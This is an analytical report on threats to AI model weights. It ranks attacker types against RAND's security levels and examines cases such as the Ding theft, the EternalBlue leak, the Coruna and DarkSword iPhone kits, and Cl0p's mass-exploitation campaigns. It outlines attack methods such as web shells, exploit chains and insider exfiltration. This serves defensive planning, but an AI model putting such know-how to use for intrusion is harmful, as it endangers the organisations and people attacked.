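The following table rates five typical attackers on all nine dimensions, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). The ratings are illustrative judgements, guided by RAND's definitions where those apply. Expertise here means skill at breaking into systems.

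| Dimension | Insider researcher | Young social-engineering crew | Ransomware group | Mid-sized state service | Top state service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Expertise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Staff and time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Prior access | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Legal cover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tolerance for being caught | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
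| Patience | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Means to use the weights | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Five attackers make ten pairs. The next table compares each pair on all nine dimensions, and then on RAND's five factors alone.

| Pair | Stronger attacker on all nine | Reason | Stronger attacker on RAND's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher and crew | Unranked | Researcher leads on access and patience, crew on five others | Unranked |
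| Researcher and ransomware group | Unranked | Researcher leads on access and patience, group on the rest | Unranked |
| Researcher and mid-sized state | Unranked | Researcher leads on access only | Unranked |
| Researcher and top state | Unranked | Researcher leads on access only | Unranked |
| Crew and ransomware group | Unranked | Crew leads on tolerance only | Ransomware group |
| Crew and mid-sized state | Unranked | Crew leads on tolerance only | Mid-sized state |
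| Crew and top state | Unranked | Crew leads on tolerance only | Top state |
| Ransomware group and mid-sized state | Unranked | Group leads on tolerance only | Mid-sized state |
| Ransomware group and top state | Unranked | Group leads on tolerance only | Top state |
| Mid-sized state and top state | Top state | At least equal on everything | Top state |

Only one pair of attackers can be ranked when all nine dimensions are compared. Tolerance for being caught is the only obstacle to ranking five of the other nine pairs. Without that dimension, the four outside attackers can be ranked completely, as they can on RAND's five factors. This is partly because the ratings follow RAND's definitions, but it also fits the expectation that money buys most of the other capabilities.

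The insider researcher is the real exception, and only because of prior access. That access means the researcher can't be ranked against any of the other four attackers on RAND's five factors. A top state service could recruit someone with the same login, and would then match or exceed the researcher on every dimension. But recruitment might fail, and the service would have to do it before the operation or spend time on it during the operation, while the researcher already has the login.

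Differences in risk tolerance are a weaker objection to a single scale, because a state can choose to take more risk when the target is valuable enough. They still matter for predicting behaviour, because a crew willing to phone a help desk twenty times in a day can get in by a route that a careful intelligence service would avoid.

### A reckless crew and a careless employee

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who broke into large technology companies in 2021 and 2022. RAND cites the group's theft of Microsoft source code as an example of a severe breach at an organisation that had invested heavily in security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, reviewed the attacks in 2023 and found that the group relied largely on cheap, well-known methods. Members hijacked employees' phone numbers, used stolen passwords,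 talked support staff into helping them and paid insiders for access. The Board worried that if such a group could break into well-funded companies, organised criminals and states could too.

These findings undermine the practice of placing attackers by their apparent resources, though they don't contradict the nesting of RAND's tiers, since a state could have used every one of the methods. A developer judging Lapsus$ by its budget and training might have put it in OC2, but RAND's experts thought that paying an employee for access was feasible only from OC3 upward. SL2 would have helped with part of the problem because it requires hardware security keys for sensitive actions, and the Board found that companies using apps or physical tokens to confirm logins held up better than those relying on text messages. A company at SL2 would still have lacked the insider threat program that starts at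 SL3.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is almost the reverse. Google hired him in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. According to prosecutors, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He then downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google. There were more than 1,000 files, according to the 2025 indictment. They covered chips, networking equipment and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The reported charges did not concern model weights.

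Ding used no exploit, needed very little money and made little effort to keep a low profile. Prosecutors said he pitched his own company in China while still at Google, and had an intern use his badge so he appeared to be in the office. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features, "but not quite as blatantly".

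In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer had argued that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release.

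Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's August ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him at sentencing on a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both can be true of someone who had poor technique but kept going for a year, with enough prior access and patience to take the files.

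The case is only indirect evidence about weights, because documents are much smaller. But a thief who spread a 2-terabyte file over the same 346 days would need to move slightly less than 6 gigabytes a day. Large file size is therefore a weak defence unless the developer also monitors small transfers or, as at SL3, prevents staff from reading the weights directly.

Ding's case also shows that a victim may not be able to tell which category an operation belongs in. An employee acting alone belongs in OC3. If a foreign intelligence service had directed the same employee to copy the same files through the same account, the operation could have belonged in OC4, but the upload records might have looked identical.

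### Insiders and syndicates in one category

OC3 is the hardest category to justify because it groups syndicates with insiders, whose strengths are nearly opposite. RAND responds that defending against either costs about the same and that SL3 includes the measures needed for both.

This reply is stronger than it looks, because many of the measures work against more than one kind of attacker. Letting fewer people reach the weights, and requiring them to use a restricted interface, limits a dishonest employee as well as an outsider who has stolen an honest employee's login. RAND tells developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities, whatever the source. Its experts disagreed only modestly about what SL3 should contain, so grouping different kinds of attackers there doesn't seem to have made the level unusually controversial.

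The cost argument does not fully support RAND's conclusion. Comparable costs are a reason to put insiders and criminal syndicates at the same level, but a developer worried about only one of them would pay for defences it doesn't need. If defending against each costs 10 units and 4 of those units cover both, defending against both costs 16, or 60 percent more than defending against one. Some developers will face mainly one of these threats. A company with a valuable model that few outsiders know about has more to fear from its staff than from organised crime, while one with a handful of trusted staff may have more to fear from organised crime.

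A union of measures chosen for each attacker separately may also fail when the attackers work together. Suppose that two people must approve any copy of the weights and that the approval system is isolated. A lone insider can't get a second approval, and an outside gang can't reach the system. An insider who connects the gang to the system may defeat both defences. RAND partly anticipates this by requiring two independent layers of security at SL3 and tests that simulate insiders. But a gang with a bribed engineer is stronger than either attacker in the OC3 definition, and a developer that expects such an attack should probably adopt some SL4 controls.

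Insiders are hard to rank because attackers of very different strength can hold that position. An insider may be acting alone, may have been paid by a criminal, or may be an intelligence officer whom a state placed in the company years ago. RAND's security levels reflect these differences, although its category titles don't. SL4 adds an advanced insider threat program and occasional integrity tests for employees, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone with physical access to the weights.

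The later framework for algorithmic secrets, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, spreads insider defences even more widely across its levels. Its second level includes exit procedures for departing staff and limits sensitive research to the teams that need it. The third adds formal monitoring of employee behaviour, and the fourth greatly tightens the separation between projects, which limits what a planted employee can reach. Weights need different controls, but the same approach would suit them. A developer at SL2 could limit staff access and tighten its exit procedures before it expects attacks from organised crime, and a developer at SL4 would not assume that its SL3 controls had dealt with insiders.

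## State hacking tools in criminal hands

A developer that builds SL3 to keep out crime syndicates assumes that they will stay about as capable as they were when it chose that level. Skills and staff take years to build up, but a hacking tool is a file that can change hands in an afternoon. In the past decade or so, thieves have published state tools, an insider has sold tools made for states, and rival spies have copied others. How much this weakens the ranking depends on how much of a state's capability an attacker gains by getting its tools.

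### The Shadow Brokers leak

On 13 August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced online that it had tools belonging to the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a team of hackers widely believed to work for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers published some of the tools as a sample and offered to auction the rest. The sample included exploits against firewalls. Cisco confirmed that one of them used a flaw in its products that the company had not known about, and began releasing fixes later that month.

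On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed several flaws in Windows network file sharing. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published a set of Windows tools that included EternalBlue, an exploit for one of those flaws. EternalBlue let an attacker run code on an unpatched machine over the network without a password and without its user clicking on anything. This made it well suited to a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

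WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment, began spreading on 12 May, four weeks after the leak and more than eight weeks after Microsoft's fix. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting in Ukraine through an update to popular accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Besides EternalBlue, NotPetya used passwords collected from infected machines, so an organisation with a few unpatched computers could lose its patched ones too.

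iVerify (2026), a company that sells phone security, cited both worms as precedents for criminals getting hold of state tools. They are poor precedents. The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea in December 2017 and NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018. One state's tool had reached two others that already had capable hackers of their own.

There is better evidence of criminal reuse from the same year. The security firm Proofpoint found that the Adylkuzz program had been using EternalBlue to install cryptocurrency mining software on other people's computers since at least 2 May, and possibly since 24 April, ten days after the leak. By January 2018 another mining network, Smominru, had infected more than half a million Windows machines using the same exploit. The operators of the Satan ransomware, which other criminals could rent, added EternalBlue to their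 product. iVerify also mentions Retefe, a program that steals from bank accounts. None of these operators had to find the flaw or write an exploit for it from scratch, but they all depended on victims who hadn't installed the March update.

### Copying without a leak

A Chinese espionage group had some of the NSA's techniques before the Shadow Brokers published anything. In 2019 Symantec reported that the group, Buckeye, had used a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, from March 2016, delivering it with its own exploit tool. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the backdoor from traffic it captured during an Equation Group attack, and found no sign that Buckeye had the rest of the Equation Group's toolkit.

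Check Point described a similar case in 2021. A Chinese group that researchers call APT31 had an exploit, which Check Point named Jian, for taking full control of a Windows machine after an initial break-in. Check Point concluded that APT31 had made Jian in 2014 by copying the files of an Equation Group exploit from 2013, and had used it from at least 2015 until Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017.

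These cases are some evidence against the idea that the top states keep a lead of several years, since for this one exploit the lead over a rival was about a year. They are weaker evidence against a boundary between states and criminals, because reconstructing a backdoor from network traffic takes a skilled team that already knows what it is looking at, and both groups had one. Still, whenever a state uses a tool, it risks giving that tool to a capable victim, which is one reason to use its best tools sparingly.

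### An insider and a broker

States don't make all of their own tools. The NSA has specialist teams, but Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains that it is reluctant to share exploits with agencies that might use them up on less important operations. Many smaller agencies can't build any. Private firms sell exploits to governments, and commercial spyware vendors sell complete systems for hacking phones. Brokers buy exploits from whoever will supply them and resell them. Uren accepts that intelligence agencies are arguably less likely than vendors to leak secrets, but doesn't think governments can manage without vendors.

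Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the firms that became Trenchant, the exploit-making unit of US defence contractor L3Harris. In April 2022 he opened an anonymous email account and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws on court documents, he signed contracts worth $4 million to sell eight of Trenchant's tools and collected about $1.3 million.

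Trenchant kept the tools on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams had "super user" access to it and copied the code onto a portable device. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its products. The company put Williams, by then its general manager, in charge of the internal investigation, which ended with one of his subordinates being fired. Williams signed a contract for another sale in June 2025. The isolated network worked as designed, since nobody broke in from outside. A developer planning to keep its weights on such a network, as SL5 requires, would also have to worry about its own administrators. Weights are much harder to smuggle out than exploit code, but an administrator could also disable the controls that stop other people from copying them.

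Williams told the FBI that two of the eight tools alone were worth about $35 million, almost nine times the value of all his contracts. This is his estimate of their commercial value, not of what they cost to build, but it suggests that theft let Operation Zero acquire the tools at a steep discount, and such transfers weaken a single scale for ranking attackers.

The contracts also promised Williams more money for updates to the tools. If a software maker fixed the flaw that a tool exploited, he could supply a new version that got round the fix. A stolen exploit normally loses value as people install security fixes, but this arrangement would have kept the buyer supplied with working tools for as long as Williams kept his job.

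No public evidence shows that the tools reached criminals, and prosecutors have never said what the eight items attack. However, Bug.hr's *Ruski špijuni koristili alate američkog L3Harrisa za hakiranje iPhonea* reports that Williams discovered a South Korean broker was reselling some of the code, and that the US Treasury has said Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that the US also imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, who has apparently founded a new company in the United Arab Emirates to get round them.

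### Coruna and the question of its origin

Taking over a modern iPhone usually requires a chain of exploits. One exploit runs code inside the web browser, others break out of the browser's confinement, and another takes control of the core of iOS, the phone's operating system. An exploit kit packages one or more chains with software that checks the phone and launches the right one. The Coruna kit contains 23 exploits in five chains and works on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1, which Apple released between September 2019 and December 2023.

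Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three users of the Coruna iPhone hacking kit during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of the kit in highly targeted operations. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. At the end of the year, a financially motivated group operating from China put it on a very large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone, in any location. Smalley's *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (2026) reports that criminals used Coruna to help steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

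Google noticed the users in that order, but they may have got the kit in a different one. Nothing published shows that one of them passed it to the next, and all three could have bought it from the same seller. Google's researchers said it was unclear how the kit had spread, but thought its spread pointed to a market for "second hand" exploits.

The identity of Coruna's maker is less certain than many reports suggest. The firmest evidence comes from Kaspersky's *Coruna*, which compares the kit's code with that of Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. Coruna and Triangulation used the same two flaws in the core of iOS. Kaspersky's Boris Larin told The Hacker News (2026) that the shared flaws alone did not prove a common author, because their details were public by the time Coruna came to light. Once they had the code, Kaspersky's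 researchers found that one of Coruna's five exploits for the core of iOS was an updated version of the Triangulation exploit. The other four shared its framework, and two of those dated from after Triangulation became public. Kaspersky (2026) said it was confident that one author had written the exploits in both, but did not name the author.

The rest is suspicion of varying strength:

- Russia's government blamed the NSA for Triangulation. The US government has neither confirmed nor denied this, as PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life* notes.
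- iVerify says it has "some evidence" that Coruna is a leaked US government framework.
- Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed Coruna at least in part, and one said the name was an internal one for a component. Bug.hr relayed their account.
- Smalley treats the link between Coruna and Williams's thefts as settled. The dates fit, since he was selling tools from 2022 to 2025, but no court document made public so far identifies Coruna as one of them.

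A professional team working for a government or its suppliers appears to have written Coruna, and Trenchant may have been that team. How the kit reached a Chinese criminal group is unknown. The uncertainty about the maker matters fairly little for ranking attackers, because criminals obtained a kit that Google's researchers considered extremely well engineered, with exploitation techniques that nobody had published, and there is no sign that the criminals could have built it.

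### DarkSword

A second kit appeared within weeks of Coruna, which suggests that Coruna was not a single accident. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a kit that chains six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. From November 2025 an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia, and customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish spyware vendor, used it in Turkey and later Malaysia. From December the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna used it against Ukrainians. Apple fixed the last of the flaws in iOS 26.3, released in February 2026, so the early users were exploiting at least one flaw that Apple had not yet fixed.

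Google published its findings on 18 March 2026. Within a week, a newer version of DarkSword was on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). By autumn, criminals were spreading it widely. One variant began infecting an iPhone as soon as an advertisement loaded while the owner scrolled through Instagram. Another group bought web traffic from an operation that had taken over an expired domain that online shops still referenced.

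iVerify's scans give some idea of the scale. About three quarters of the infections it detected came from criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, Smalley reports, and the rest from commercial spyware such as Pegasus, which its maker sells only to governments. The company sells protection against these attacks and its consumer figures come from people who chose to scan their phones, so the proportions may not hold for iPhones in general. The change in who uses such tools is nevertheless hard to dismiss. In December 2024 iVerify was reporting Pegasus infections, and neither kit was on the market.

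### What comes with the file

Working code transfers well. DarkSword's Saudi, Turkish and Russian users could all break into iPhones with much the same exploits, but Google's and iVerify's analyses found large differences in how they handled them:

| User of DarkSword | Matching the exploit to the phone | Hiding the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Group targeting Saudi Arabia | Sent the wrong exploit to some versions of iOS | Weak at first, better within weeks |
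| PARS Defense customer in Turkey | Correct | Disguised the code and encrypted its delivery |
| Suspected Russian group | Correct, but had no support for iOS 18.7 | Left the code readable, with comments and debugging messages |

At one point, the Saudi campaign's software did not support iOS 18.7, which Apple had released two months earlier. Google's researchers suspected that someone had written that version months before the group obtained or used it. The Russian group also lacked support for iOS 18.7 in attacks that continued into March 2026, although other users had it the previous November. A buyer gets the tool as it was when copied, and it becomes outdated without the maker's help.

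In a second announcement, iVerify (2026) argued that the Russian group had probably not written DarkSword, because the comments on its server were in Russian while the exploit code had English names and instructions. It also said that both campaigns were discovered because this group and Coruna's Chinese users were careless. Having the code evidently doesn't give a group the skill to stay hidden. State groups don't always have that skill either, since PARS Defense's customer was more careful than a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia.

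Criminals also had to supply the parts of the operation that turn access into money. Coruna's Chinese users had a payload that searched for bank details and cryptocurrency wallets, and Google's researchers noted that it lacked the usual features of a surveillance vendor's product. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) studied a group that wrote none of the original kits and specialises in advertising. Between May and November 2026, they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and to targets in over 47 countries. The group's software records which advertising channel produced each stolen wallet. The group already knew how to reach large numbers of people, and the kits gave it a better way to attack them.

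Reaching a particular person takes a different skill, but criminals can partly replace it by buying targeted ads. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026) notes that ad buyers can choose an audience by device, iOS version, location and interests. A criminal could use this to target iPhone owners near an AI company's offices, but would still need to know which engineer can access the weights and what to do after getting into that engineer's phone.

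Fresh flaws usually don't transfer, partly because a tool loses value as more people know about it. In September 2023 Operation Zero offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits. The top price is twice RAND's budget ceiling for a standard state operation. DarkSword cost nothing once it was on GitHub, but by then Apple had fixed all six flaws. The table compares the dates for the three tools that criminals are known to have used:

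| Tool | Fix available | In criminal hands or public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 14 March 2017 | 14 April 2017, published | One month |
| Coruna | January 2024, for its newest route into the browser | End of 2025, first seen in criminal use | Almost two years |
| DarkSword | February 2026, for the last of its flaws | March 2026, published | Five to six weeks |

An organisation that installed every update within a month would have been safe from all three, at least at the point of entry. But three cases are a small sample, and they may make defence look easier than it is. Outsiders learn about stolen tools when someone publishes them or uses them widely, so a group that quietly bought a new exploit and used it on one company might never appear in such a list. Updates also could not have blocked the Cisco exploit at first, because the Shadow Brokers published it before there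 was a fix.

Techniques from a hacking tool can remain useful after the flaws it exploits are fixed. Google's researchers warned that Coruna's users now had techniques they could combine with newly found flaws, and criminals may have begun to do so. MoldyRoost's leaked software assigns each phone to one of four kits. One of them, GhostWave, is for phones that already have the fixes against DarkSword. It reuses part of DarkSword and refers to an exploit for iOS 26.3. Roshan and Stein didn't find that exploit in the leaked files, so it may exist elsewhere or may only be planned.

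### How far a leak lifts a criminal group

For a target that patches quickly, a leaked exploit adds little risk once the fix is out. SL1's software updates already guard against known exploits, so the scale's tiers don't need to change.

A leaked exploit with no fix is more serious, and how serious depends on the security level. A company at SL3 should already expect to face a zero-day, so a syndicate that buys a stolen exploit saves time and money but stays within its category. At SL2, however, a lone professional who gets a fresh state exploit for free is well outside the OC2 description. The exposure can also last a long time when nobody knows about the theft. Williams began selling in April 2022, and Trenchant did not hear from the FBI until October 2024.

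If a target patches slowly, a leaked state tool greatly improves a criminal group's odds at the steps the tool covers. Suppose a criminal group and a state have the odds from the earlier three-step example, with the group completing 12.5 percent of its operations and the state about 34 percent. A leaked tool that makes success at one step certain doubles the group's figure to 25 percent, which closes more than half of the gap. If the same unpatched flaw is present at every step, as it was on the networks that WannaCry spread through, the tool may get the group through all three steps, which would eliminate the gap.

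Few AI developers are likely to leave their servers unpatched for a year, so an employee's own phone is the likelier weakness. In March 2026 researchers estimated that 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running versions open to DarkSword, according to Jacobs, in *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*. iVerify found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of company devices, against 1.07 for consumers. It attributed the difference partly to companies forcing their staff to install updates, but the company rate was still only about a third lower.

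An infected phone can expose stored passwords and the tokens that keep someone logged in, so an attacker could enter a company's systems as the employee. A developer that requires hardware security keys and lets staff reach the weights only through a restricted interface would still have some protection. A developer that relies on passwords and assumes that only governments can break into an iPhone would be vulnerable to criminals who infect phones through paid advertisements.

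## Criminal campaigns that exploit many organisations at once

The criminals who spread DarkSword through advertisements attacked whoever loaded one. Extortion gangs do much the same to companies through mass exploitation, using one flaw against very many organisations in a short time, ideally before most of them have installed a fix. Such a campaign has great reach, meaning that it compromises many targets, as when a gang copies files from a thousand exposed servers. It often has little depth, which is the ability to penetrate well-defended targets, as when an intelligence service spends a year getting into one isolated network.

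RAND's scores capture depth, because each covers a single operation. How much risk reach adds is a separate question.

### How a campaign works

Cl0p, a Russian-speaking extortion group that spells its name with a zero, has run the best-documented campaigns. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory that the US cyber defence agency issued with the FBI, covers its earlier attacks. Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, cover a later one. The method barely changed:

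1. The group finds or buys a zero-day in a business application that many organisations connect directly to the internet and use to store sensitive files.
2. It runs the exploit against every such server it can find and installs a web shell, a small program that accepts commands through ordinary web requests.
3. It copies the stored files and mostly leaves the rest of the victim's network alone.
4. Weeks later, after sorting through the files, it emails the victims' executives and threatens to publish what it took.

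The group appears to delay the emails deliberately. An early demand would alert the vendor and the other victims, so the group first copies data from as many organisations as possible.

Very little of this work has to be done by hand. From 27 May 2023 Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product for sending files between organisations, that let anyone on the internet run commands on the product's database. According to CISA, the group installed a web shell with almost the same file name as a legitimate part of MOVEit. Through it, the group could list every stored file with its size and owner, download any of them, create an administrator account called "Health Check Service" and retrieve the keys to cloud storage connected to the product.

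MOVEit's maker, Progress Software, released a fix on 31 May, four days after the attacks began. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* counted 2,773 affected organisations and about 95.8 million people by 28 June 2024. The thieves had taken data from only hundreds of MOVEit installations, which means many of these organisations lost files that someone else held for them. In some cases the victim's vendor used a contractor whose subcontractor used MOVEit.

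### From file transfer to business software

Cl0p had already attacked file-transfer products made by Accellion in 2020 and 2021. In early 2023 it claimed about 130 victims in ten days through another, GoAnywhere. CISA reported no sign of lateral movement, the spread from a first machine to others on the same network, in the GoAnywhere attacks. The group has since moved on to software that holds more than files in transit:

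| Software | First known exploitation | Vendor's fix | First claim or demand | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit Transfer | 27 May 2023 | 31 May 2023 | 6 June 2023 | 2,773, many through suppliers |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 9 August 2025 | 4 October 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Dozens |
| PTC Windchill and FlexPLM | June 2026 or earlier, before the fix | Soon after 17 June 2026 | About 20 July 2026 | More than 40 named by Cl0p |

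Companies use Oracle E-Business Suite to run their finances, orders and logistics. The attackers exploited it for eight weeks before Oracle released an emergency fix, and there was suspicious activity as early as 10 July. They sent their demands from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of hacked email accounts, whose passwords they had probably bought on criminal forums.

Estimates of the number of victims of Cl0p's Oracle campaign vary. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News (2025) that he believed there were dozens, compared with hundreds in some earlier Cl0p campaigns. *Over 100 Organizations Affected in Oracle Hacking Campaign by CL0P Ransomware* (Apostol, 2025) relayed reports that the total could pass one hundred. SecurityWeek's *Nearly 30 Alleged Victims of Oracle EBS Hack Named* counted only those listed on Cl0p's website. None of these figures is exact, because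 a gang's own list can include false claims and leave out victims who paid.

The 2026 campaign is more relevant to AI developers because the attackers took engineering and design data. The Hacker News' *Cl0p Affiliates Target Internet-Exposed PTC Windchill and FlexPLM with Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that they collected it from manufacturers, car makers and aerospace companies that used Windchill and FlexPLM to manage product designs. PTC issued its warning on 17 June, by which time attackers were already installing web shells, according to LeMagIT's *Cl0p revient avec une nouvelle campagne d'exploitation de vulnérabilité*. By 19 August Cl0p had listed Shell, Philips and Fiserv among more than 40 alleged victims (Kovacs, 2026, *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign*).

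Philips confirmed only an attempted attack on a single company server. Цензор.НЕТ's *Російськомовне кіберугруповання Cl0p заявило про злам майже 50 компаній*, which relays Reuters, also quotes the threat analyst Brandon Parsons, who thought Cl0p probably targets popular business software rather than particular companies.

"Cl0p" may not be a single attacker. Google's researchers have seen at least one other actor, with different methods, use the brand, and they did not formally attribute the Oracle campaign. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the group usually behind Cl0p was involved, but could not rule out that several actors had used the same flaw. An analyst who puts Cl0p in OC3 may therefore be giving one rating to several teams of different ability.

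### One flaw and 1,500 companies

A campaign can also have both reach and depth, depending on what the exploited software does. Managed service providers look after other companies' computers, and many used Kaseya's VSA software to do so remotely. On 2 July 2021, affiliates of REvil, a gang that let other criminals use its ransomware for a share of the proceeds, exploited a flaw in VSA. Redmondmag's *REvil Ransomware Attacks Used Zero-Day Vulnerability in Kaseya's IT Management Software* (2021) reported about 60 affected providers and almost 1,500 of their business customers, or roughly 25 per provider.

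The attackers did not have to break into each customer separately, because VSA already had permission to install software on the customers' machines. Dutch researchers had found the flaw and told Kaseya about it before the attack, according to The CyberWire's *The Kaseya ransomware attack*, but Kaseya had not yet fixed it everywhere. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* names Yaroslav Vasinskyi, then 22, as one of the accused. He was later sentenced to 13 years and seven months for his part in REvil's operations.

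Kaseya's customers could have had good defences against strangers and still been infected, because the ransomware came through a tool they trusted. For an AI developer, the equivalent tool is any product that can run commands on the servers holding the weights.

Criminals can reach hundreds of organisations without a zero-day. US agencies warned in August that the Medusa ransomware group had hit more than 500 victims and could exploit newly disclosed flaws within 24 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *Medusa Ransomware Hits 500-Plus Victims*). Monthly updates would have been enough against EternalBlue, Coruna and DarkSword, but they would leave a company exposed to Medusa for weeks at a time.

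### States and a ransomware group at the same door

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents within an organisation. In July 2025 several attackers exploited flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first attempts to 7 July and names three groups. Two of them, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, are Chinese state groups. The third, Storm-2603, which Microsoft believed with moderate confidence to be based in China, began deploying ransomware through the flaws on 18 July.

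At the point of entry, the state groups had no visible advantage over Storm-2603, which deployed ransomware. Linen Typhoon, one of the state groups, has specialised in stealing intellectual property since 2012 and has usually relied on existing exploits. After breaking into the first server, Storm-2603 switched off Microsoft's security software, extracted passwords from memory, moved to other machines and used the network's central settings to distribute the ransomware. It could attack many organisations and also get some way into their networks, at least where internal defences were not strong.

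However, Storm-2603 is not a clear example of an ordinary criminal group. Microsoft had found no links between it and other known Chinese actors but said it could not confidently judge the group's objectives. The wider pattern is clearer. Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant told CyberScoop that the early exploitation was broad and opportunistic, and that actors with varied motives would later use the same flaw.

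The attackers stole cryptographic keys from SharePoint servers, which could let them back into a patched server that kept its old keys. Microsoft told customers to change the keys as well as install the fix. New SharePoint flaws came under attack in 2026, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerabilities in Microsoft SharePoint* (2026).

### How many zero-days criminals use

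Individual campaigns could give an exaggerated idea of how often criminals have such exploits. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, provide Google's yearly count of flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was public. There were 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, and The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) gives the split:

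| Type of attacker | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% |

Most of the spyware companies that Google tracks sell mainly to governments. Combining the first two rows on that basis gives states and their suppliers 33 of the 42, almost four times the criminal number, which supports the order in RAND's scale. The criminal count has also not risen steadily, with ten in 2023 and five in 2024. It is never zero, though, and one zero-day is enough for a campaign. In four of the five years to 2025, Google saw zero-days exploited by FIN11, the group it most often associates with Cl0p, or by clusters linked to FIN11.

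The table leaves out the 48 flaws that Google couldn't attribute, and it covers only exploitation that somebody detected. The true criminal share is probably smaller than 21 percent, because a spy who uses an exploit on two targets may go unnoticed for years, while a gang that emails hundreds of executives reveals its own attack. The count also doesn't measure the number of victims. Breaking into one phone can take three or more flaws, whereas Cl0p hit thousands of organisations starting from one flaw in MOVEit. More recently, Google reported an exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI for a wide-scale attack.

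Mass exploitation also makes it harder to place an operation in one of RAND's categories. Random targeting suggests OC2, but Cl0p's zero-days and resources look more like OC3. The category can depend on whether a whole campaign counts as one operation or many. Suppose a zero-day costs $1 million, the entire OC3 budget. Spread over the 130 victims that Cl0p claimed through GoAnywhere, it costs about $7,700 each, which is within the OC2 limit of $10,000. A company that thinks it is too unimportant to justify a $1 million attack may therefore still face a $1 million exploit.

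### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose a criminal operation has a 2 percent chance of stealing a developer's weights and a state operation has a 60 percent chance. If criminals run 100 operations, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. Criminals need only 46 operations to exceed the state's 60 percent.

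These percentages are invented, but they show that the number of attempts can outweigh a large gap in the odds of a single operation.

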